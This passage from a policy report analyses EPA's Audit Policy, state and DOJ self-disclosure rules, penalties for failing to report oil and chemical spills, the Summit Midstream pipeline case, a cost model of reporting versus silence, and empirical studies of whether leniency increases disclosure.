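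His company would have trouble with other conditions. The 21 days do not extend the deadline for the spill notice, and the notice does not count as a disclosure under the policy. According to EPA, the company must also file through an online portal. The co-worker's earlier email to the state would probably defeat the claim, because a whistleblower reported first. The policy also excludes a violation that "may have presented" an imminent and substantial endangerment, so the company could lose relief even if the oil never reached the town's water intake. Freedom Industries, whose neighbors complained before it reported its leak, would have failed on similar grounds.

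A small spill that threatens nobody is more likely to qualify for a penalty reduction. EPA states that releasing a pollutant does not by itself disqualify a company.

The failure to report a release may qualify even when the release itself does not. Suppose auditors reading a plant's old maintenance logs find that a chemical leak last year exceeded the reportable quantity but hurt no one, and that nobody reported it. EPA may still grant relief after a missed deadline if the company makes the report late and takes measures to prevent a repeat. If the company discloses the violation to EPA within 21 days of the auditors' discovery, it could have most or all of the gravity-based penalty waived.

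That assumes the auditors were the first to discover the violation. If the shift manager knew that night how much had leaked and that nobody had reported it, the 21 days probably ran out long before the audit. The company also gets no relief if its failure to report led to serious harm or to an imminent and substantial endangerment.

A company may find it harder to qualify under the policy for a late notice than for a missing one. If it called nine hours after the spill, the government has a record of the time of the call. A company that admits the call was late will struggle to show that EPA would not have noticed.

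A company that reports a spill can also lose penalty reductions for other violations at the same site. Once inspectors arrive, the site is under investigation, and EPA will generally not reduce penalties for anything the company's auditors find there afterwards. For example, overdue tank inspections that would have qualified for a reduction a week earlier no longer qualify. A company with many undisclosed violations at a site therefore loses more by reporting a spill there. EPA could fairly answer that the company should have audited the site sooner, and that it can still disclose violations at its other sites.

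### How often EPA has applied the harm exclusion

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EPA denied relief because of serious harm or endangerment "less than a dozen times". One case involved a release that forced the surrounding community to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death. In 2000, after more than 2,700 facilities had disclosed violations, EPA had not yet used this exclusion.

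The overall denial rate, fewer than one for every 2,500 facilities, may not apply to companies that have had a spill, because most of those facilities had probably not had one. EPA (2021) reported in a newsletter that more than half of the disclosed violations were reporting violations under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA). That law requires companies to tell local authorities about the chemicals they store and release, and a missing inventory form rarely hurts anyone. EPA has not said how many of the 28,000 facilities disclosed a harmful release. If only 100 did, a dozen denials among them would be a 12% denial rate.

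Companies also choose whether to apply. A lawyer whose client has just contaminated a river may advise against filing because of the exclusion. Even without it, the client would often fail the independent-discovery condition, because other people notice a large spill. Since late 2015, EPA has not ruled on most disclosures when it receives them, so some cases it would have denied may never have reached a decision. The figure is equally consistent with EPA reading the exclusion leniently and with the exclusion being so clear that few companies test it.

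### The eDisclosure system

EPA used to handle disclosures by letter and negotiation, and the volume strained its staff. On December 9, 2015, EPA launched eDisclosure, an online portal that sorts disclosures automatically. The portal had received more than 2,800 disclosures by March 2021.

EPA divides eligible disclosures into two categories. Category 1 covers EPCRA violations that meet every condition, with some exceptions. The portal immediately issues a notice that resolves the violation without a civil penalty, and EPA spot-checks these cases later. Category 2 covers nearly everything else, including violations of the Clean Water Act. The company gets only an acknowledgement letter, and EPA decides whether the company qualifies for relief if it considers enforcement action.

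EPA put failures to report a release in Category 2, even when the company meets all nine conditions. A company that discloses that it never reported a chemical leak has therefore admitted the violation in writing and received only a letter acknowledging the disclosure. EPA maintains that the letter has significant value because it may demonstrate good faith. EPA also concentrates its review on concerns such as criminal conduct and imminent hazards, so most companies that receive a letter probably hear nothing more, although a company can't be sure of that when it decides whether to disclose.

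The portal doesn't allow extensions of the 21-day filing deadline, and a company that files on day 22 automatically receives a letter stating that it is ineligible. A company that needs longer than 60 days to correct a violation can ask for more time, up to 180 days after discovery.

### Better terms for new owners

Since 2008, EPA has offered better terms to companies that have just bought a facility. To qualify, the buyer must not have run the facility before the purchase, caused the violation or been able to prevent it. The buyer has nine months after the purchase to disclose violations or sign an audit agreement with EPA.

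EPA does not charge such a buyer for what the previous owner saved by not complying before the sale. If the buyer corrects the violation promptly, EPA also does not charge it for the financial benefit of delaying capital spending, but the buyer still pays for operating costs it avoided after taking over. Violations covered by an existing agreement can still qualify if inspectors arrive during the audit.

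The harm exclusion is also narrower for new owners. A violation that began before the sale can qualify even if it caused serious harm, unless it led to a death, an evacuation or another catastrophic event. A buyer that finds a tank has been leaking into the groundwater for years may therefore get relief that the seller could not. The buyer also has less reason to keep quiet, because someone else is at fault. EPA reserves the right to pursue the seller, who gets no reduction from the buyer's disclosure.

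### What a policy cannot promise

The Audit Policy is guidance, not law. EPA may depart from it in a particular case or revise it without public notice, and it gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. It applies only to settlements, so a company that rejects EPA's offer cannot rely on it at trial. Republic Steel could invoke a statute when prosecutors used its own spill notice, but a company that believes it met all nine conditions and still receives a full fine has no comparable remedy.

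Some companies asked EPA to turn the policy into a regulation, which would have made it more predictable. EPA refused because a policy is easier to amend than a regulation, and because it considered the existing policy a success. In its survey of companies that had used the policy, 88 percent said they would use it again, but the survey did not include companies that had distrusted the offer and stayed silent.

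The policy does not bind other parties. Environmental groups may use a company's disclosure in their own lawsuits, as Waste360's *EPA Sets Corporate Audit Policy* warned in the policy's early days. A settlement with EPA does not resolve a state's claim, so a company that wants to resolve both claims has to disclose to EPA and the state.

### State privilege and immunity laws

Many states passed laws with stronger protections. An audit privilege lets a company withhold its audit documents from regulators or courts, while audit immunity bars penalties for violations that the company finds and discloses. Hester (2022), in *Privilege by Design*, counted 27 states that had passed privilege or immunity statutes since 1993, one with equivalent rules, and 19 with published policies. Four of the 27 later repealed their statutes or let them lapse. Alaska's legislature passed its statute in 1997 over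 the governor's veto.

These laws do little for someone reporting a spill. According to Hester, the protection covers only information the company was not already legally required to disclose. Texas also denies immunity for violations that cause injury or substantial harm off site, according to a study of other states' laws by Louisiana's environmental regulator (LDEQ, 2019).

EPA has opposed both state privilege laws and state immunity laws. It objects to privilege because investigators and the people harmed cannot see documents that may show what caused a violation, how much damage it did and how to prevent another. It objects to immunity because states lose the power to punish serious violations. EPA had leverage because a state that runs a federal environmental program must be able to impose civil and criminal penalties. In its principles for reviewing state laws, EPA advised states to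 use policies instead of statutory immunity. It also reserved the right to bring its own cases against companies that a state had forgiven.

Hester, who has worked on audits and privilege disputes as a lawyer, takes a more favorable view of keeping audits secret. He argues that so many states now protect audits that federal courts could recognize a limited privilege. As of 2000, when EPA revised its policy, federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize one in government investigations. But Hester concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on whether these protections improve companies' behavior, and he proposes a field experiment to find out.

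Texas received 839 disclosures of violations in fiscal year 2019. EPA's portal received no more than 622 from the whole country in any year from 2016 to 2020. The comparison is rough, because one federal filing can cover many facilities and Texas has a lot of industry, but it at least suggests that companies make use of a statutory promise.

EPA's case against privilege is stronger than its case against immunity. Privilege can hide the facts from a neighbor whose well is contaminated, and an exception for serious harm doesn't help her if she never learns of the harm. An immunity statute that excludes serious harm, as the Texas one does, is closer to what EPA offers companies, with the important difference that a regulator cannot withdraw the immunity.

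### Criminal prosecution

EPA can only recommend whether to prosecute a company; the Justice Department (DOJ) decides. The department's environmental prosecutors have had a voluntary disclosure policy since 1991. Under a later version, DOJ's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2024), they would not seek a guilty plea from a company that voluntarily disclosed a crime, cooperated fully and repaired the damage, unless there were aggravating factors such as a threat of serious harm to the environment or public health.

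DOJ's policy was much less useful than EPA's to a company reporting a spill. DOJ did not treat a disclosure as voluntary if the law already required it, so a mandatory spill notice could not qualify. The company also had to disclose to prosecutors, not just to a regulator.

According to *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the Department of Justice replaced this policy in March 2026 with one that covers nearly all corporate crime. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates and makes amends, if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly fails to qualify can normally expect a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the sentencing guidelines. Disclosing only to a regulator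 may now count as voluntary disclosure in some circumstances.

The new policy may treat a spill report more generously. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, one of the policy's requirements is that the company had no existing duty to disclose the conduct "to DOJ". Spill notices go to the National Response Center, which is not part of the Justice Department, so a company that reports a spill could still qualify if the requirement is read literally. If prosecutors read it more broadly, the company could still get a non-prosecution agreement, according to McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy*. Severe harm remains an aggravating circumstance.

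None of these policies protects the supervisor. EPA may recommend prosecuting individual employees even when it does not recommend prosecuting the company. The Justice Department's 2024 policy required the company to identify everyone substantially involved in the misconduct, whatever their rank. The 2026 policy also aims to hold individuals accountable. Prosecutors cannot use his spill notice against him, but his employer may have to give them everything else it knows about what he did.

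### The policy in 2025 and 2026

EPA has kept the Audit Policy in place, and in June 2026 its website still listed the same nine conditions and the same reductions. In December 2025, EPA's acting enforcement chief sent enforcement staff a memo, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025). He told them to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits, and to look first for the quickest way to bring a violator into compliance, which often need not involve formal enforcement. The memo is internal guidance and gives companies no rights.

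This approach could weaken the Audit Policy even as EPA promotes it, because companies that do not expect a penalty have less to gain from a reduction. When EPA revised the policy in 2000, it cited a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey in which more than 90 percent of companies that conducted audits said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did.

Pritzlaff noted that emergencies involving significant harm may still require immediate formal enforcement. The Audit Policy excludes most of these cases. A company responsible for a serious spill therefore still faces enforcement, with little prospect of a reduced penalty. A company responsible for a minor spill can seek a reduction, but EPA may be less likely to fine it in the first place.

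## Penalties for failing to report, and when reporting costs less than silence

Cutting the fine for a company that reports makes reporting cheaper. Congress has also increased the penalties for failing to report, through prison terms, daily fines and the loss of legal defenses. How severe these penalties need to be depends mostly on how likely the government is to discover an unreported spill.

### Current sanctions

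The Clean Water Act's five-year maximum sentence for failing to report an oil spill applies whether the person in charge reports it a few hours late or never reports it. Under CERCLA, the maximum for failing to report a chemical release is three years, or five for a repeat conviction. The U.S. Code (2018) sets the same maximums for sending a notice that the sender knows to be false or misleading.

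EPCRA, the emergency-planning law, punishes failure to report with up to two years in prison, but convictions are harder to get. According to EPA's summary, the crime applies to an owner or operator who acted knowingly and willfully. The night-shift supervisor could therefore go to prison for not calling the National Response Center, but probably not for failing to call the local emergency committee.

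The daily fines are listed in *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. They normally rise each January. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left them without the inflation figure they needed.

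| Law | Maximum prison term for silence | Maximum civil fine for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | 5 years | None listed; the spill itself can cost $59,114 a day or $2,364 a barrel |
| CERCLA | 3 years (5 for a repeat conviction) | $71,545 a day ($214,637 for a repeat violation) |
| EPCRA | 2 years for a first conviction | $71,545 a day ($214,637 for a repeat violation) |

The gap in the first row is odd because the U.S. Code lists civil fines for spilling oil, disobeying a cleanup order and breaking spill-prevention regulations, but none for late notice. A regulator can ask for a larger fine for the spill, since courts must weigh the violator's culpability and its efforts to limit the damage. But to punish the failure to report, the government has to bring a criminal case, and it seldom does. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, which compiles federal prosecution data,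 showed two convictions in a partial count for fiscal 2026 under the whole U.S. Code section on oil spills, which also covers other offenses.

A company can lose far more under the Oil Pollution Act. The act caps what a responsible party owes for cleanup and damages, at $350 million for an onshore facility before adjustments. The cap does not apply if the party fails to report an incident that it knows or has reason to know about. The party also loses defenses that would otherwise free it from liability completely, such as proof that an unrelated third party caused the spill.

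For most spills, the threat of losing the liability cap for failing to report has little effect, because the damage never comes near the cap. Enbridge's Michigan spill, which cost more than $767 million to clean up, was large enough for the cap to matter. But a company also loses the cap if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, so a badly run company may already have lost it before deciding whether to report. The rule probably matters more to shipowners, whose caps can be as low as $16 million for a large double-hulled tanker.

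### Summit Midstream's pipeline in North Dakota

Summit Midstream Partners owned 96 miles of underground pipeline near Williston, North Dakota. The pipes carried produced water, a salty, oil-contaminated fracking waste, from about 37 well sites to a disposal facility. When it pleaded guilty, Summit admitted in the Department of Justice's *Joint Factual Statement* (2021) that a pipe ruptured on August 17, 2014, 178 feet from Blacktail Creek.

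Pressure at the nearest well site fell that day from above 500 pounds per square inch to below 100. Summit had started the line without outlet meters, so it could not compare the water going in with the water coming out. In October its construction manager emailed colleagues about "extreme low pressure", and an engineer replied, "Not good. We may want to consider shutting down." Summit kept the line running. In November the oil company whose waste Summit carried told it that 115,000 barrels had gone missing in October. The oil company followed up on December 3, and then twice more because nobody had answered. Summit had installed outlet meters in September, but did not connect them to power until December 24.

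On January 6, 2015, a contractor for the oil company noticed that Blacktail Creek was flowing while everything around it was frozen. A Summit operator came out, tasted the water and found it very salty, and Summit shut the line down. The leak had lasted 143 days and released more than 700,000 barrels (29 million gallons), and it was large enough to show up in satellite photographs.

At 5:39 that evening a Summit vice president emailed the construction manager that the company thought it had a leak. Summit called the National Response Center at 4:38 p.m. the next day, about 23 hours later. By then its managers had held a conference call about the leak and hired cleanup contractors.

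The call was misleading as well as late. The caller reported an unknown quantity of saltwater, suggested 7 a.m. that day as the time of the incident, and did not think there was a sheen. The same person had been on that morning's conference call, the notes of which mention oily water on the ice and a loss of liquid that the company had suspected for some time.

Two days after the report, Summit's vice president of engineering calculated from the pressure and meter data that the leak had begun in August and exceeded 700,000 barrels. He emailed his figures to the chief executive and the general counsel. On January 21, after an EPA official asked for a volume, Summit reported "potentially 70,000 barrels". It did not mention that this number covered only the two weeks since the outlet meters came on. Summit gave EPA the same estimate in a certified answer that September. It also withheld the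 engineer's email from the grand jury as legally privileged. Prosecutors later contacted him and learned that he had done the analysis on his own, not for the company's lawyers.

A federal judge fined Summit $15 million and put it on probation for three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Pipeline Company Sentenced for Largest-Ever Inland Oil Spill*. Summit and a related company also paid a civil penalty of $20 million, which the federal government and North Dakota split evenly, according to ELR's *United States v. Summit Midstream Partners, LLC*. Summit said it spent more than $50 million on cleanup, about half of which its insurers reimbursed.

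Summit's criminal fine included $14.5 million for the spill and only $500,000 for failing to report it, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Plea Agreement* (2021). Yet failing to report is a felony, while a negligent spill is a misdemeanor. The usual maximum fine for a company for that felony was $500,000, although the law also allows a fine of twice the gain or loss that a crime causes. The parties used that alternative for the spill but not for the late report. One likely reason is that the loss from the late report would have been hard to prove. Summit had already stopped the flow, so most of the damage from its reports would have come from officials planning for a spill a tenth of the real size.

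The reporting charge also covered only the period from January 6. Prosecutors treated the months of low pressure and missing barrels as negligence, although the *Kennecott* decision suggests that a strong suspicion can trigger the duty to report. Summit had changed hands in 2020, so the company had new owners and new management when it was fined. The new owners knew about the potential liability when they bought the company, and presumably paid less as a result. The plea agreement left prosecutors free to charge individuals.

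### Paying informants

Someone else's contractor exposed Summit's leak by chance. In ship-pollution cases, US law makes exposure less dependent on chance by paying informants. A ship's engineers can pump oily waste overboard in mid-ocean and falsify the log. The authorities will rarely see it happen, but several of the crew may know. A court may pay up to half of the criminal fine to the person whose information led to a conviction, according to Justia's *2005 U.S. Code* (2005). Congress added that provision in 1987. The government may also pay informants up to half of a civil penalty, according to OpenJurist's *33 USC 1908*. If a court fined a shipping company $4 million, a junior engineer who informed on it could receive $2 million, probably more than he would earn in decades at sea.

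CERCLA also offers an award for information about failures to report a release, but OpenJurist's *42 USC 9609* gives the maximum as $10,000, and few people would risk a career in a small industry for that amount.

Large awards have drawbacks. Managers who fear informants may tell fewer people about a leak, including people who could help stop it. An informant whose share grows with the fine has some reason to let the violation continue. Awards also have no effect when only one person knows about the leak, as with the supervisor on his night shift.

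### The choice between reporting and silence

A company that has just discovered a spill can compare the two options using five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the government finds out about the spill if the company stays silent.
- *f* is the ordinary fine for the spill.
- *r* is the fine the company pays if it reports.
- *c* is the cost of lawsuits and lost reputation once the spill is public.
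- *s* is the extra penalty for having stayed silent.

A company that reports pays *r* + *c* for certain. A company that stays silent pays *f* + *c* + *s*, but only if the government finds out. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

*r* + *c* < *p*(*f* + *c* + *s*).

Suppose the government discovers 20 percent of hidden spills, the fine is $10 million, lawsuits and lost reputation would cost $5 million, and the regulator waives the whole fine for anyone who reports. With no penalty for silence, staying silent costs 20 percent of $15 million, or $3 million on average. Reporting still costs $5 million in lawsuits and lost reputation, so it costs less than silence only if the penalty for failing to report, *s*, exceeds $10 million.

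If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, silence already costs $7.5 million on average, and no extra penalty is needed. The table varies only the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence with no extra penalty | Extra penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.75 million | More than $85 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | More than $35 million |
| 20% | $3 million | More than $10 million |
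| 33.3% | $5 million | Any amount above zero |
| 50% | $7.5 million | None |

Raising the chance of discovery from a fifth to just over a third has the same effect here as a $10 million penalty. This supports using inspectors, satellite monitoring and awards to informants, which all make discovery more likely.

At a 20 percent chance of discovery, every $1 million the regulator charges for a reported spill adds $5 million to the penalty needed to deter silence, and every $1 million in lawsuit costs adds $4 million. A rule that kept spill reports out of civil suits could therefore do a lot to encourage reporting, but people downstream would lose evidence they could have used in court.

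The actual penalties for silence are small by comparison. Summit's $500,000 fine would add only $100,000 to the average cost of silence in this example. Under CERCLA, a company fined at the maximum daily rate would have to stay silent for 140 days before its fines passed $10 million. Any law with a fixed maximum fine, including the new AI reporting laws, has this weakness when hidden incidents are unlikely to be discovered.

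Raising the penalty *s* doesn't help once it exceeds the company's assets. If a company has $12 million in assets, a 20 percent chance of losing everything costs it $2.4 million on average. It would therefore rather stay silent than report and pay $5 million, however high the statutory maximum. Freedom Industries, which filed for bankruptcy eight days after its spill, was such a company. Prison is a stronger threat in these cases because the company's bankruptcy doesn't protect the manager who decides whether to report from a prison sentence.

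The formula also uses the same *c* whether the company reports the spill or is caught hiding it. In practice, jurors may be harsher on a company that hid a spill, and the damage grows while nobody is cleaning it up. If lawsuits over a concealed spill would cost $15 million and lawsuits over a reported one $5 million, silence costs $5 million on average, the same as reporting. Companies that think this through have more reason to report than the table suggests. The supervisor's calculation is different because a large part of his *c* is his job, which he may lose by reporting even when the company as a whole would gain.

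### What a reporter should pay

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) concluded that *r* should equal the fine a violator could expect if he stayed silent, or be slightly less. With a 20 percent chance of a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $2 million. A violator who reports pays that amount for certain, which is what one who hides pays on average, so the offer does not make violations any cheaper. The government saves money because it does not have to track down violators who come forward. Violators who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

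The incentive to report depends on the government continuing to search for violators who stay silent. If an agency dismissed its inspectors because it was receiving many reports, violators would be less likely to be caught, and fewer would find it worthwhile to report.

The $2 million figure assumes that the violator faces only the fine. If reporting also exposes the company to $5 million in lawsuits, while silence costs $3 million on average, the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that the government would have to pay the company $2 million to make reporting equally attractive. A heavy penalty for silence avoids this. With *s* at $20 million, silence costs $7 million on average, so the regulator can fine the company almost $2 million for a reported release and still leave reporting less expensive than silence.

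Leniency and penalties for silence can both encourage reporting, but leniency can weaken the incentive to prevent spills, while a penalty for silence strengthens it. Suppose a spill happens in an empty marsh where nobody would sue, so that *c* is zero. Without leniency, the company expects to pay $2 million per spill, which gives it a reason to maintain its valves. If the regulator waives the whole fine for companies that report, a spill costs the company only the cleanup. In the main example, the company paid an average of $3 million per spill when it could hide, and pays $5 million once the penalty for silence, *s*, is high enough to make it report. The company then has more reason to prevent spills, and officials learn about those that still happen.

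There is still an argument for generous terms. Robert Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, pointed out that a violator who reports can clean up straight away, while one who hides will often clean up only if the government catches him. Suppose that spending $2 million on the first night would prevent $12 million of damage, and that a company hiding the spill has a 20 percent chance of being caught. Even if a cleanup after discovery worked just as well, there would be no cleanup four times out of five. A report is therefore worth an average of $8 million to the public in avoided damage, net of cleanup costs, on top of any saving on investigators. For oil and chemicals, this benefit seems more important than the savings that Kaplow and Shavell identified, because a cleanup after discovery usually works much less well. The argument is weaker for violations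 that do no further harm after the first day, such as a missing inspection record.

### Companies that choose not to look

A company can report only the releases it knows about, so a heavy penalty for failing to report gives it a reason not to look for them. Jennifer Arlen (1994) described a related problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. When a company is liable for its employees' crimes, monitoring them discourages some crimes but also produces evidence of the rest, which makes the company's conviction more likely. If that added risk outweighs the benefit of deterring crimes, the company saves money by monitoring less, and higher fines can strengthen this incentive.

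With the numbers above, an *s* of $12 million is enough to make a company report every leak it finds. A company with good sensors reports each leak and pays $5 million. A company without sensors doesn't know about its leaks, so the penalty for silence doesn't apply, and it pays $3 million per leak on average. The sensors therefore add $2 million to the average cost of each leak, not counting their purchase price. Catching leaks early would offset some of this, perhaps all of it for a company leaking valuable oil, but Summit was leaking only waste.

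Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, treated this as two problems that a regulator has to solve together: getting companies to look for violations and getting them to fix what they find. A regulator could solve both by making the fine depend on how hard the company had looked. In the example, raising the fine from $10 million to $20 million for a company without adequate sensors would make ignorance also cost $5 million per leak, so the company would gain nothing from it. But regulators often can't observe how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered rules that don't require this, including lower fines for violations that companies disclose.

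The legal standard of knowledge can also discourage companies from avoiding finding leaks. A company loses its liability cap under the Oil Pollution Act if it had "reason to know" of an incident it did not report, so it can't keep the cap by ignoring a pressure gauge. The criminal charge requires actual knowledge, which may be why prosecutors dated Summit's offense from the moment someone tasted the creek. Summit's employees blamed the missed warnings on "noise" and a rush to expand. The admitted facts don't prove that anyone avoided finding the leak on purpose, though a company that wanted to avoid finding it could have behaved in much the same way.

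Regulators can also order companies to monitor. Summit's civil settlement required a centralized computer system to track its pipelines, according to the Department of Justice's *Pipeline Company to Pay $35 Million in Criminal Fines and Civil Penalties*. This is probably the best approach for pipelines, where everyone knows what to measure. But EPA's Audit Policy excludes violations found through required monitoring, so the more monitoring companies are ordered to do, the fewer of their discoveries qualify for a lower fine.

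### The problem of the late reporter

Suppose the supervisor panics at two in the morning and doesn't report the release, then regrets it by noon. A severe penalty for late reporting, meant to make him call at once, now gives him a reason never to call.

With *s* at $12 million, prompt reporting costs a company $5 million and silence costs $5.4 million on average, so it should report. If it misses the deadline and the law imposes the full penalty on late reporters, reporting costs $17 million, while silence still costs $5.4 million. Raising the penalty widens the gap, because a late reporter pays the increase for certain but a silent company pays it only if caught. George Stigler illustrated the general problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) with a thief who has no reason to stop at $5 because the punishment for taking $5,000 is the same.

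Spill law creates this problem in several places. The crime of failing to notify "immediately" is complete after a fairly short delay, and a longer delay does not raise the maximum sentence. Read literally, the Oil Pollution Act removes the liability cap whether a company reports late or never. Someone who reports late may also lose use immunity. Kennecott Copper reported late and was convicted, and another late reporter might conclude that the company should not have called at all.

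The remedy is a graduated penalty, which rises with each period of delay but always stays well below the penalty for concealment. Suppose a company that never reports faces an *s* of $20 million, so that silence costs $7 million on average. If prompt reporting costs $5 million, the regulator can charge up to $2 million for lateness before silence becomes cheaper. At CERCLA's maximum daily rate, the charge for lateness would stay below that limit for the first 27 days. After that, the regulator would have to stop increasing the penalty, or the company would do better to stay silent.

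That margin can shrink if the oil disperses. If the chance of discovery drops to 15 percent, silence costs only $5.25 million, and a company that reports late has three days before hiding the spill becomes cheaper. The charge for delay should therefore rise steeply at the start and then level off. A daily rate doesn't suit this because a company that calls two hours late owes the same as one that calls twenty hours late, and a town may need to close its water intake within those hours.

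Under a lenient schedule of penalties for lateness, a company could wait to see whether anyone notices the spill and report only when discovery looks likely. The schedule could address this as the Audit Policy does, by withdrawing the lower penalty once an inspector finds the spill or a whistleblower reports it. Late reporters would then get the lower penalty only if they came forward while they still had a real chance of avoiding detection.

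## Evidence on whether leniency changes reporting and compliance

The calculations in the previous section assume that companies compare the cost of reporting with the cost of not reporting. Economists have tested parts of that assumption, mostly using disclosures under EPA's Audit Policy.

For environmental violations, there is reasonable evidence that leniency brings more reports, little sign that it brings reports of serious events, and conflicting evidence about whether it reduces harm. People who favor leniency often treat these three effects as one, but a company might disclose 500 missing forms and not report a leak, or report every leak without preventing any.

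### Who discloses

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, built a comprehensive data set on the Audit Policy to study why facilities disclose. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency and enforcement pressure both seem to matter, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts.

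The main weakness is that regulators target facilities they suspect rather than choosing at random, and those facilities may simply have more violations to disclose.

*Corporate self policing and the environment* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. It compared 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy and had been caught. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, though large companies disclosed more than small ones. But EPA often has to inspect a company to catch it, so the companies in the comparison group had probably faced plenty of enforcement themselves, which makes any effect of inspections hard to detect. Short and Toffel's result is therefore more convincing.

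Neither study shows how many disclosures companies would have made without any leniency. EPA introduced the Audit Policy everywhere in the country at once, so there were no facilities without it to compare. Differences between states provide limited evidence. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) reports that earlier work by the economist Sarah Stafford found that self-policing policies generally made disclosure more likely.

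Field studies also miss violations that nobody found. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the accidents themselves and varying the rules. Friesen and Gangadharan (2011), in *Economic and Intrinsic Motivations for Dishonesty*, made reporting compulsory for some participants and voluntary for others. Such experiments can isolate the effect of a rule on individual honesty, but they are a poor guide to what a supervisor will do when he could go to prison.

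### What companies disclose

If leniency worked as EPA hoped, companies would disclose the kinds of violations that EPA considers worth pursuing. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2004) tested this by comparing 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary enforcement cases from the same years. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but 17 percent of those in the ordinary cases.

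| | Audit Policy disclosures | EPA administrative cases | Civil court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Spills | 0.2% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Violations of Superfund's duty to report a release | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Average proposed fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Over six years, companies disclosed roughly seven spills and three or four failures to report a chemical release under Superfund. The fines in the table are the amounts EPA proposed before any reduction for disclosure, so they roughly measure how serious each violation was. Even within the oil-spill section of the Clean Water Act, the average proposed fine was $1,175 for a disclosed violation and $5,021 for one in an administrative case.

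Three large cases strongly affect these percentages because they account for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. In one, the telephone company GTE disclosed that it had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore repeated the comparison counting only one violation per case, and paperwork still made up more than 70 percent of the disclosures.

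A harder problem is that ordinary enforcement cases reflect what EPA looks for rather than what companies do. If inspectors concentrate on discharges and ignore missing forms, disclosures will look minor by comparison even when companies disclose a representative sample of their violations. The Audit Policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, which explains some of the difference. The study is good evidence that the policy brought in few reports of serious events, but it doesn't show how many serious events companies did not report.

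Paperwork violations can also be serious. A fire crew arriving at a warehouse needs to know what is stored there, so a missing inventory of a very dangerous chemical could matter more than a slow leak of a mild one.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the fine steers companies toward disclosing paperwork violations. Disclosure removes only the gravity-based part of the fine, so it lowers a company's expected fine only if that part's share of the total is larger than the chance of escaping detection. A company with a 20 percent chance of getting caught gains from disclosing only if more than 80 percent of the fine is gravity-based. GTE was well above that threshold. It had saved just $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, so the gravity-based part, $2.38 million, made up 98 percent of the total. In the earlier example of the missing containment wall, only a sixth of the fine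 was gravity-based, so the company would gain from disclosing only if it thought EPA had a better than 83 percent chance of catching it.

This explanation works for missing equipment but not for unreported releases. The fine for not reporting a release should be almost entirely gravity-based, which ought to make disclosure attractive, yet hardly anyone disclosed one. Fear of lawsuits is a likelier reason. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that citizens generally cannot sue over a reporting violation that a company has corrected and disclosed, but a company that admits to an old chemical leak may give its neighbors a case for damages.

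They also say that some companies may disclose minor violations to distract regulators from major ones. They could not test this, and their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive.

### Accidents and inspections after a disclosure

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined facilities after they disclosed. It matched 688 disclosing facilities with others that had not disclosed, for a total sample of 19,986. Each match was in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The study followed both groups for up to five years.

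It measured "one-time" releases of toxic chemicals, which come from events such as tank ruptures rather than routine operations. After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer of these releases than the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year, from an earlier average of 1.7. Facilities with no recent violations or enforcement actions accounted for the improvement; their releases fell 23 percent. Releases fell only 7 percent at facilities with a worse record, which could easily have been chance.

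Inspectors also visited disclosing facilities 17 percent less often, and again the change was confined to facilities with clean records. So a company already known for breaking the rules does not seem able to keep inspectors away by disclosing trivial violations. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that disclosers also complied better with regulations.

Matching on past inspections and violations can't remove every difference between companies that disclose and companies that don't. A diligent new environmental manager, for example, may disclose a company's old violations and replace its old tanks in the same year. The facilities also reported their own releases, and inspectors came less often after a disclosure, so some of the drop may reflect less reporting rather than fewer accidents.

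The comparison is also between facilities that used the policy and those that could have but didn't, so it is better evidence about companies that commit to policing themselves than about the lower fines that attracted them. Whether companies keep that commitment seems to depend on the regulator too. *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review account of related research by Short, reports that watching companies works better than warning them.

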